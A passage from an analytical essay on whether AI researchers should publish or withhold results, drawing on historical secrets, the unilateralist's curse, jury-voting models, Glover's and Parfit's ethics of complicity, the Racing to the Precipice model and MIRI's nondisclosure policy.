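| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| The RSA method | Cocks | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Public key exchange | Williamson | August 1976, on paper | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
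| The full GPT-2 model | OpenAI | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months |
| How to train a model like o1 | OpenAI | September 2024, at release | January 2025 | 4 months |

An average of the last column would be misleading, because the table can include only secrets that someone else rediscovered and that the first discoverer either admitted to later or left papers about. Suppose half of withheld results take others 2 years to find and half take 50. Someone who surveys them after 10 years will see only the first half and calculate an average of 2 years, when the true average is 26.

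The table also omits discoveries whose withholding was never disclosed. Someone compiling it in 1990 would have known about RSA and differential cryptanalysis, but not that GCHQ and IBM had found them first. Schneier noted that even after GCHQ's announcement, outsiders didn't know whether the NSA had discovered public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British. Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that IBM's team had known.

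The table can also miss very short secrets. If a scientist withholds a result and a competitor publishes it the following week, usually nobody writes about the delay. Historians know about the five weeks at Columbia because Szilard kept his letters and the subject turned out to be very important. So the table may omit many very short and very long secrets, and nobody can say which group is larger.

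Outsiders also knew more in the AI cases than in the cryptographic ones. Nobody at MIT knew that Cocks had a working method, while everyone who used o1 could see that training a model to reason at length was possible and useful. Knowing that something is possible can matter more than any technical detail. Ellis did not attempt encryption without a shared secret until he learned from the Bell report that speech could be kept private without one, and he then needed only a few minutes to see how to prove his own result. Competitors who see a working product have an even better reason to search for the method behind it, and they know roughly what to look for.

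If the researcher's company uses her method to train models, competitors may notice falling prices or faster releases and start looking for a cheaper way to train. But they would see no sign of the detector, because checking a model for concealment doesn't visibly change it.

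## When many people decide separately

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, like groups at Columbia and in Paris, noticed in 1939 that fission releases neutrons. He vowed to tell nobody because he saw the discovery as a threat to mankind, and others may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project. They probably give him too much credit, since Joliot's papers had already led British scientists to alert their government. But the story illustrates their argument that a group acts too often when any member can act alone on their own judgment. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even if everyone in the group is unselfish.

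Suppose researchers at five laboratories have each found the same method, and publishing it would do harm. Publication has a true value of −1, where keeping the method private counts as 0, but nobody knows this. Each researcher's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each publishes if her estimate is above 0. To do so here, she has to overestimate the value by more than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The probability that at least one of N researchers publishes is

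P = 1 − 0.8413^N

The chance that at least one researcher publishes is 58% with five researchers and 82% with ten. None of them is biased, but publication depends on the highest estimate in the group, and the highest of five exceeds the true value by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

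The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all five researchers rely on the same essay, they will tend to be wrong together. If shared sources account for half of the variance in each error, the probability that someone publishes falls from 58% to 41%. If they account for all of it, publication is no more likely with five researchers than with one.

N includes everyone who can publish, not just the discoverers. A researcher who privately shares her method with ten colleagues creates a group of eleven people, any of whom might conclude in good conscience that it should be published.

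The five researchers can compensate by requiring a higher estimate before publishing. If each publishes only when her estimate is above about 0.83, the probability that anyone publishes the harmful method returns to 16%. A good method would still usually be published. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five would publish 98% of the time, compared with 84% for a lone researcher who publishes whenever her estimate is above 0.

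### Conforming without agreeing

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good in such situations. Each should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. The paper discusses several ways to do this.

People can begin by sharing their evidence and arguments. But when the question is whether to reveal a secret, sharing these may reveal it. The researcher can't ask other laboratories whether they have found her method without revealing that it exists.

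If the people deciding can't talk to each other, each can assume that her own estimate is the highest in the group and ask what publication is probably worth in that case. Experienced bidders make a similar correction when they bid less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, for people who start out thinking positive and negative values are equally likely, the best threshold for publishing is 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. They doubt that many people can reason this way in practice, since real decisions rarely come with precise numbers.

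Alternatively, each person can keep her own opinion but let the group decide. She can follow existing laws and customs, or press for a majority vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, she can publish only if she thinks a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would help.

The table compares some of these methods for five people with independent errors.

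| How the five decide | A harmful method (−1) comes out | A beneficial method (+1) comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 98% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any of them can veto publication | 0.01% | 42% |

Voting does well because the result depends on the middle estimate rather than the highest, but it's less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the ability to act only because they decided long ago that the action was a bad idea. If only people able to build frontier AI voted, for example, those who found it too dangerous to learn how would have no say, which would skew the result toward approval. A vote among everyone AI affects would avoid this, but most of them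 know little about the method in question, and explaining it to them would amount to publishing it.

### What if everyone reasons carefully?

The researchers in the example don't consider what it means to be the only one who wants to publish. A more careful researcher would notice that her choice matters only if the other four don't publish, because the method comes out anyway if any of them does.

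Suppose publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five researchers has an impression that is right 75% of the time. If one of them has a favorable impression and knows nothing else, she should think there is a 75% chance that publishing is good. But if the other four follow their own impressions, her choice matters only when all four of those impressions are unfavorable. Her impression favors publishing by 3 to 1, and theirs together count against it by 81 to 1, so the probability that publishing is good falls to 1 in 28, or about 4%, and she should stay silent.

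The others can reason the same way and also stay silent whatever their impressions. If they do, she learns nothing from their silence, so she should go back to 75% and publish. Neither policy is stable if everyone adopts it. With these numbers, the stable policy is to publish 43% of the time after a favorable impression and never after an unfavorable one. If everyone follows it, nobody can improve the expected outcome by changing only her own policy.

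Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analyzed the same problem for juries that must be unanimous to convict. One vote to acquit prevents a conviction, just as publishing one paper ends a secret. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent may reasonably defer to them and vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that requiring unanimity can make it likely that juries will both convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people.

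In the example with five researchers, a harmful method comes out 43% of the time under the careful policy, down from 76%. In a larger group, that probability would level off at about 42%, whereas it approaches certainty when people just follow their impressions. However, a beneficial method now stays secret 14% of the time. Counting both kinds of mistake, the careful researchers are wrong 29% of the time, compared with 38% for the naive ones. One researcher deciding for all of them would be wrong only 25% of the time, and a majority vote only 10%. So careful reasoning makes the curse milder, but people who can coordinate still do much better.

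There is some evidence that people reason this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports an experiment with groups of three and six. When a conviction had to be unanimous, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes roughly matched the theory, but group decisions matched it less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if jurors can talk first, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial, it can be rational for everyone to vote honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity produces the fewest mistakes.

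### Does conformity have a good record?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor their principle, because progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas called it "embarrassing for our argumentation" that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

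Bostrom and colleagues suggested two explanations. People may once have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky. Different people's bets on science weren't independent, so together they may amount to one large gamble that happened to turn out well. Luck would be no reason to keep gambling, but if people are still too deferential, more conformity could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think deference has declined in science, where people now win prizes for originality. That seems right for publishing AI research, where being first brings credit. It seems much less true of employees who could lose their jobs for warning the public about their own company.

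*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further. It argues that fear of punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so opponents of an action should point to specific harms instead of a general rule. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov. But Tubman and Schindler defied people who didn't share their idea of the common good, whereas everyone in the model has the same goal. Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped prevent an action by judging a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. People also tend to remember the mavericks who were right, but others did serious damage. Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, and their descendants ruined crops and pasture.

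Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, because society gains from the few that succeed. The curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. Armstrong wrote that future AI belonged in all three categories. AI companies now do more testing before release than in 2016, but a published method usually goes through no comparable trial, and nobody can recall it.

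### When anyone can block

Groups in which any one member can stop an action do too little. If the five researchers are co-authors, each with a veto, a paper with a true value of +1 is published only 42% of the time. The other 58% of the time, at least one of them underestimates its value badly enough to block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

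To conform, each co-author must now be more willing to go ahead. If each blocks the paper only when her estimate is below −0.83, the probability that someone blocks it falls to 16%. So the curse gives people who disagree with the rest of their group a reason to hesitate, whether they want to act or to stop others from acting, and isn't a general argument for inaction.

Leaking a capability fits the original curse most closely. Anyone with access to the files can leak it, a leak is irreversible, and the danger grows with the number of people who have access. The danger may be greater than in the model, because some people leak secrets for money.

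Publishing a safety result can involve either problem or both. If several laboratories have the result and any of them can release it, the group will tend to publish too readily. But a single laboratory may publish too little if a co-author, a manager or a company lawyer can stop a paper. These tendencies can offset each other. Suppose each of five laboratories needs approval from three people, and all fifteen people make independent estimates of the result's value. At least one laboratory will then publish a result worth −1 in only 2% of cases, and a result worth +1 in 99% of cases. The few researchers who can be sure that only they have a result don't face the unilateralist's curse.

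Someone whose departure would end a joint project can block it alone, so she should be slower to leave over a private doubt. If the others can carry on without her, she has no veto, and leaving may achieve little. A pause agreed among AI companies is also a joint project, and any company can end it by resuming work. Whether we describe that company as starting a dangerous training run or as spoiling a pause, it should be reluctant to resume on its own estimate alone.

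### "If I don't, someone else will"

The curse is about people who act because they think the action is good, but others take part in an action they think is harmful because they expect it to happen without them. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist who works on chemical weapons agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research, but correctly notes that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer could use the same excuse.

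He distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. To test that claim, he imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each taking a plate of 100 beans from a different villager. The bandits then have moral doubts, so the next week each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody notices the loss of one bean. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover as writing that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers are as hungry as before.

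Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contribution should count as its fraction of the total. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If 100 similar acts together produce a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, gives pollution as a typical case. Many small improvements to AI training may be another.

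Other harms happen only when a total crosses a sharp threshold, as when a candidate wins an election by one vote. Kagan (2011) describes the resulting puzzle, in which the outcome is bad if enough people do something, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. The usual reply relies on expected value. Suppose a company begins a new training run after every 50 efficiency improvements, and each run does 100 units of harm. A researcher who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 50 chance of providing the improvement that triggers the next run, so her expected harm is 100/50 = 2 units, the same as an equal share of the run's harm. The reply fails if she knows that her improvement can't affect when any run begins. Similarly, Glover says that a person who knows her vote won't decide the election needs some other reason to vote.

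In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed harms that no individual could have prevented. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. He counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

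Parfit's principle fits a team that builds a dangerous system together better than it fits a single replaceable engineer. If everyone on the team had refused, the company might have hired others, and the harm would have happened anyway. Under the principle, the group that caused the harm would then have to include the people willing to replace the team, even though those people did nothing. So the principle doesn't settle what a replaceable engineer should do.

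Parfit also thought that replaceability can be a good reason to leave. He imagined 100 trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. One person could join three others there or save ten people elsewhere. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth volunteer will take her place on the platform, so 110 people are saved instead of 100. She would miss this if she credited herself with a quarter of the miners, because 25 lives seem better than ten. An engineer likewise has to compare what happens if she takes a job with what happens if she doesn't, including what her replacement would do.

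Glover thinks this comparison often weakens the weapons scientist's excuse. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not bother to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI job does 10.5 units of harm a year if the researcher takes it and 10 if the next applicant does. If she refuses, she'll do safety work worth 3 units, and if she accepts, the other applicant will do something else worth 1. Accepting gives −10.5 + 1 = −9.5 and refusing gives −10 + 3 = −7. Refusing is therefore better by 2.5 units, though she might credit herself with preventing 10.5.

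A refusal can also influence colleagues. When this effect repeats, Glover calls it a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If each resignation causes half of another on average, one resignation leads to a total of two, including the first. If each causes 0.9 of another, the total is ten. Glover warns that people usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so an unknown engineer shouldn't count on starting one. He also admits that side effects don't always favor refusing. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no chance of another job might do more good by accepting. The scientist could also take the job and work slowly, though Glover warns that someone who has to deceive his colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

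Some people refuse to do harm themselves whatever the consequences, like the arms trader who turns down a sale that his competitor will make. Glover names this attitude after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person could let a lie rule the world but not take part in it. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that the person refusing can stay morally pure, and that the attitude depends on a doubtful moral difference between acts and omissions. He also thinks people confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing with the decision. Solzhenitsyn's own defiance is a poor example of a refusal that changes nothing, though, because it had a large influence in Russia.

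### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

A natural response to the weapons scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover discusses an objection by the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the description of an act has to include everything that affects its results. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. The research would happen either way, which is what the scientist said. Leaving other people's behavior out of the description gives a different answer but can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because the world would be safer if every country did, and then find itself the only one without weapons.

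It's more useful to ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does made the same choice. Suppose 1,000 engineers at AI companies share the researcher's worries, read the same arguments and weigh them in much the same way. If she decides to resign, that is evidence that many of the others will too. Suppose also that the companies can fill only 800 vacancies. If she alone resigns, they can easily replace her and the work continues as before, but if all 1,000 resign, 200 jobs stay empty, or one for every five people who leave.

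Philosophers disagree about whether she should count that fifth of a job as an effect of her choice. According to causal decision theory, she should consider only what her resignation causes, and it doesn't cause the others to resign. According to evidential decision theory, she should consider what she would expect to happen if she learned that she had resigned, which includes their resignations. In the usual test case, two identical reasoners choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Under evidential decision theory they should cooperate, since they will almost certainly make the same choice, but under causal decision theory they should not.

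Choosing as a group doesn't always favor refusing. If the 800 replacements care less about safety, the harm from all 1,000 engineers leaving could outweigh the benefit of the 200 empty jobs. People can also easily overestimate the size of their group. Her decision is hardly any evidence about what an engineer who thinks the danger is imaginary will do, because he reasons differently. AI would be safer if everyone stopped, but she can't infer from that what will happen if only she and the people like her stop.

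### Caution in a race

Companies that compete to build AI may not share a goal even if they reason alike. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model works as follows:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
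- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

When μ is large, differences in ability matter more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now has an extra probability ε of causing a disaster, which costs it ε/n. No team can gain by changing its safety level alone when these are equal, that is, when

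s = μ / (en)

If this is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
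| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and in most situations so does having more teams. Surprisingly, everyone is safer when teams know less about how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk because the winner will probably be so capable that it doesn't need to cut corners.

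In the same model, with five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 and no information about capabilities, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If one team switches to full safety and the others don't react, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, and the total risk falls only to 58%. If the other four know about the switch, they raise their own safety to about 0.48, and the risk falls to 50%. If the team instead leaves the race and nobody takes its place, the risk also falls to 50%. If a similar team replaces it, the risk returns to 60%.

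So in this example a cautious team does most of its good by giving its rivals less reason to hurry, which is a reason to make precautions public and easy to verify. But the numbers aren't estimates of the actual danger. The model leaves out laws and small accidents that could serve as warnings, and it assumes that every team correctly judges how much risk it is taking. A team that underestimates the danger would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

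Sharing information therefore has different effects in the two models. People who want the same outcome make fewer mistakes if they share their estimates of whether an action is good, but rivals may take more risks if they learn how close the race is. When there is no enmity between teams (e = 0), every team in the race model takes full precautions, however many teams there are. So Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

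## Abstention as a standing policy

Anyone can adopt a rule for themselves immediately, without waiting for rivals to build trust. Some researchers and companies have tried abstention, which means refraining as a general rule rather than deciding case by case. The research group with the longest record of abstention is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades.

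### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls this "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

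Soares had several reasons. MIRI was doing what he called deconfusion, which means making vague ideas about things like optimization precise enough to reason about. He didn't think outsiders would gain much from unfinished thoughts, and writing them up took time. He also couldn't tell what else the work might lead to. It might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number. This controls errors but doesn't make any calculation faster, so MIRI could safely share that kind of insight publicly. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't classify a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Since nobody can easily tell the two kinds of insight apart in advance, Soares wanted delays before release, potentially very long ones.

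He also thought that working in public made people think less well. MIRI's researchers, Soares included, reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't checked, and checking took a lot of effort. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was dangerous. Soares expected this secrecy to produce a significant net speed-up in research. His evidence was the researchers' own reports, though, and people can feel freer without making more progress.

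He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside feedback, and raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. The longer it waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about, a search for new foundations for AI that people could align, had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed, and he didn't name secrecy as a cause. Money doesn't seem to have been the problem, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million in support that year. Most ambitious research fails anyway, and there was no similar project done in the open to compare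 it with. But secrecy made the failure less useful to other people, who couldn't see what MIRI had tried and so couldn't tell which of the three explanations was right.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives a more detailed account of secrecy at MIRI, where Kwa worked for a year from September 2022. Soares mentored Kwa's small team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Members could share their own ideas at their discretion, but they needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group. This rule was hard to apply because the whole point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it came from, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his specific theories from the team because he considered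 them close to capabilities insights.

Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious with infosec". The team had feared that Soares's mindset would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI. A member of the team later estimated, very roughly, a 15% chance that the mindset was useful for capabilities at all. If it was, it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing. By these estimates, talking raised the chance of harm from about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier, when the team had more confidence in its methods, the same person would have put the chance that the mindset was useful at 45%, which makes the increase about 16 percentage points instead of 5.

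By Kwa's account, silence also delayed useful criticism. When the team finally discussed its plans with an outside researcher, the researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa also attributed the poor results to the team's inexperience, a lack of concrete problems to work on, and difficulty communicating with Soares.

Kwa and Soares drew opposite conclusions from the team's low chance of success. Soares thought sharing his theories with the team wasn't worth the risk. Kwa thought a team with no results probably had no dangerous ideas either, and needed more help. Kwa's view seems better for a project that has been stuck for a year, but nobody knows at the start whether a project will get stuck. He suggested working in public until the results become impressive and then going private. But competitors may notice the change,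 as Flyorov did when papers on fission disappeared from the journals.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Byrnes, who publishes some of his ideas and withholds others, said he didn't know MIRI's secrets, so he couldn't tell who was right. Another reader of *I Would Have Solved Alignment* thought MIRI no longer led the debate on AI safety, partly because it had published so little since the mid-2010s. A third replied that putting research before communication had been a reasonable bet while MIRI was optimistic about its research.

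MIRI itself has changed direction. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. He said MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. One MIRI member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and that regulators needed technical work on safety standards.

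Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have since drafted such an agreement for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute still supports a small amount of technical alignment research, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. These gifts followed a year of public campaigning around a bestselling book, so they are weak evidence of whether donors mind secrecy.

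### The appeal to stop publishing

MIRI restricted only its own staff, but the 2024 appeal asked all alignment researchers to discuss their ideas about AI only in private, with people they trust. It argued that many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that the builders have more money. It added that alignment is the harder problem and needs more steps that must be done in order. It said researchers should therefore ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities, and held that the answer was almost never yes.

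The author answered each of the usual excuses. An idea that is already public can still become better known, so people shouldn't spread it further, even slightly. A tiny effect isn't excused by its size if it is in the wrong direction. Researchers who have nobody to talk to should keep their ideas to themselves, and those who can't should stop thinking about AI.

Several people replied that ideas don't help capabilities as easily as the appeal implied. They argued that the field has far more ideas than it can test, and that researchers mostly ignore new ones without strong experimental evidence. The valuable part is knowing which ideas work, and that takes experiments. One commenter who had come to worry more about leaks still agreed. He recommended keeping quiet about a trick shown to speed up training, but saw little danger in untested theories. By that standard, MIRI's deconfusion work,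 which rarely came with experiments, would have been fairly safe to discuss.

Another reply estimated that at least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress would speed up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half. Combine this with Christiano's earlier guess that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Let B again be the speed-up that safety researchers cause by accident, as a fraction of what they would cause on purpose, and suppose all of it comes from publishing. Each month, publishing then gains 0.5 months of safety progress and does enough harm to cancel up to 0.1 × B × 10 = B months of it, so publishing is better as long as B is below 0.5. At Christiano's guess of 0.1, the benefit is five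 times the harm, while someone who puts B at 1 should side with the appeal.

A critic argued that the disagreement depends instead on how much of the work labeled alignment helps with alignment at all. If hardly any does, publishing it has no benefit to set against the harm, and the appeal seemed to be based on a belief close to this. But in that case the researchers should change what they work on, because keeping useless work private doesn't improve it.

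Other people worried that safety researchers would do less with the time gained if they stopped reading each other's work. One added that published research had helped win academics' support, which had in turn helped with policy. Another objected that a civilization's best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". Soares reported the opposite from the closed retreats, but both may be true, since a small group can talk freely in private while the field as a whole becomes less able to correct its mistakes.

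In the discussion, the author retreated to a milder position, saying the purpose had been to make people weigh the effects of publishing, because many published by habit. The author was also content for people to publish research on what goals an AI should have, rather than on how to give it those goals, and gave decision theory as one example. Someone objected even to this exception, thinking that studying agency would contribute slightly to capabilities.

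### If the worried people leave

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* discusses a broader kind of abstention that it calls individual withdrawal, in which people who fear AI refuse to work on it, invest in it or publish about it. The paper argues that nearly all forms of withdrawal do more harm than good.

The first drawback he gives is that fewer careful people will be working where AI is built. In 2023 he thought that people who took the danger very seriously would probably build the first system with human-level abilities, but not if they all resigned. Byrnes agreed that caution was better than carelessness and probably necessary for survival. But he noted that experts strongly disagree about whether it would be enough, and that companies could be much more careful than they were. He also pointed out that a company would presumably make less progress without its worried employees.

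The second drawback is weaker safety research. Companies that worry about AI hire alignment researchers and give them computing power, advanced models and colleagues who will use their results. One commenter replied that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models. He argued that if people follow the theorists' advice and it is wrong, alignment research slows down, but capabilities research slows down more. That holds only if others don't take over the capabilities work, and the author's main complaint was that they would.

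His argument about jobs is weaker than it looks. He wrote that more qualified people wanted to do alignment research than there were positions for. If so, when someone turns down a safety job at an AI company, another applicant who cares about safety will take it, and the company loses little. The loss is larger when someone worried about safety turns down a capabilities job, because the next applicant is less likely to share that worry. It is larger still when a company closes its safety team.

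Some people think that safety researchers at AI companies do net harm even if they are good at their jobs. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned that people who join the industry to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. Those who stay in safety may make products more reliable and so more profitable, as in the earlier case of the house-cleaning robot. According to the 2024 appeal, OpenAI would use any insight into how its models work to build more dangerous ones sooner. Safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is. Whether these harms outweigh the benefits depends on what the company would do without its safety staff. If it would hold its models back without them, Dai's worry about solving problems that company leaders can see applies to the whole safety team.

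Byrnes wanted people to keep asking and answering such questions about themselves. Someone who takes a job at OpenAI to argue for safety should check after a while what she is working on, whether she has argued for anything, and whether her colleagues are changing her mind in ways she wouldn't endorse. This is good advice, though people are poor judges of the last point, and a large salary makes it harder to judge honestly.

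The third drawback is lost credibility with governments. To most people, "AI capabilities research" is simply AI research. If everyone who fears AI leaves the field, politicians who ask its experts will hear that there is nothing to fear. The author noted that a 2023 statement on extinction risk listed leading AI researchers first, and thought it had such an effect because of those names.

The best objection to this part of the essay was that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers who warn about AI, gained much of their credibility from not working at leading AI companies. Experts whose salaries depend on building AI are less convincing about its dangers. The author answered that both men first became prominent by publishing AI research, which people who fear AI now discourage, so new professors would be selected partly for not caring about the risk.

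A hypothetical example shows how this selection works. Suppose 1,000 people are about to become AI researchers, and 200 of them fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. If 150 of the 200 choose other work on principle, and people without such fears take their places, the share of worried researchers falls from 20% to 5%. A survey would then make experts seem much less concerned than before, even though nobody has changed their mind. The effect on decisions could also be large. If a company or ministry picks ten of these researchers at random for a panel, the chance that at least one of them is worried falls from 89% to 40%.

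If nobody replaces the 150 who withdraw, the field shrinks by 15%, which could slow progress noticeably, and the share who are worried falls to about 6%. So withdrawal slows progress the most where replacements are scarce, but it changes the balance of opinion by almost the same amount whether or not those who leave are replaced.

The example leaves out what the 150 people do next. One commenter pointed out that talented people who avoid AI can still work on policy or earn respect in another profession, and that if enough of them refuse to work on AI, their refusal becomes evidence of what informed people think. Another commenter expected the selection effect to take decades. The author disagreed, noting that OpenAI started in 2015 and had raised the profile of AI risk by 2022. Given how fast systems are improving in 2026, someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has more reason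 to worry about who works at the leading companies now than about who will be a professor in ten years.

The essay also lists drawbacks of abstention for people further from the research. If worried investors and software developers avoid AI, there may be nobody at the companies they would have funded or joined to raise their concerns. This drawback seems the least important, but abstaining also achieves the least here, because such people rarely control how others build the most capable models.

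The author leaves the reader to estimate how much time withdrawal gains. Christiano's figure of a few days for several years of his own work suggests that an average researcher who withdraws gains well under a day. But this average is a poor guide for the few people whose work matters most.

### Between silence and full publication

A researcher who rejects both extremes still has several options. The table compares them.

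| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics with little spillover | There is no dangerous result to leak | Researchers crowd into fewer topics and may avoid the important ones |
| Private sharing | Safety teams can use the result | Every recipient can leak it, and outsiders can't check it |
| Delay | The choice stays open while people learn more | Others lose time to build on the result, or rediscover it |
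| Staged release | People can watch for misuse before it spreads | Others may copy the full version first |
| Case-by-case review | Useful results come out and dangerous ones don't | Review takes time, and reviewers make mistakes |

Choosing safer topics is the only option that needs no secrecy. It suits a researcher who is equally good at several subjects, but some work has side effects because it's important. The withdrawal essay argues that anyone who learns how to build an aligned general intelligence must also learn something about how to build a general intelligence, so promising alignment work will usually have implications for capabilities.

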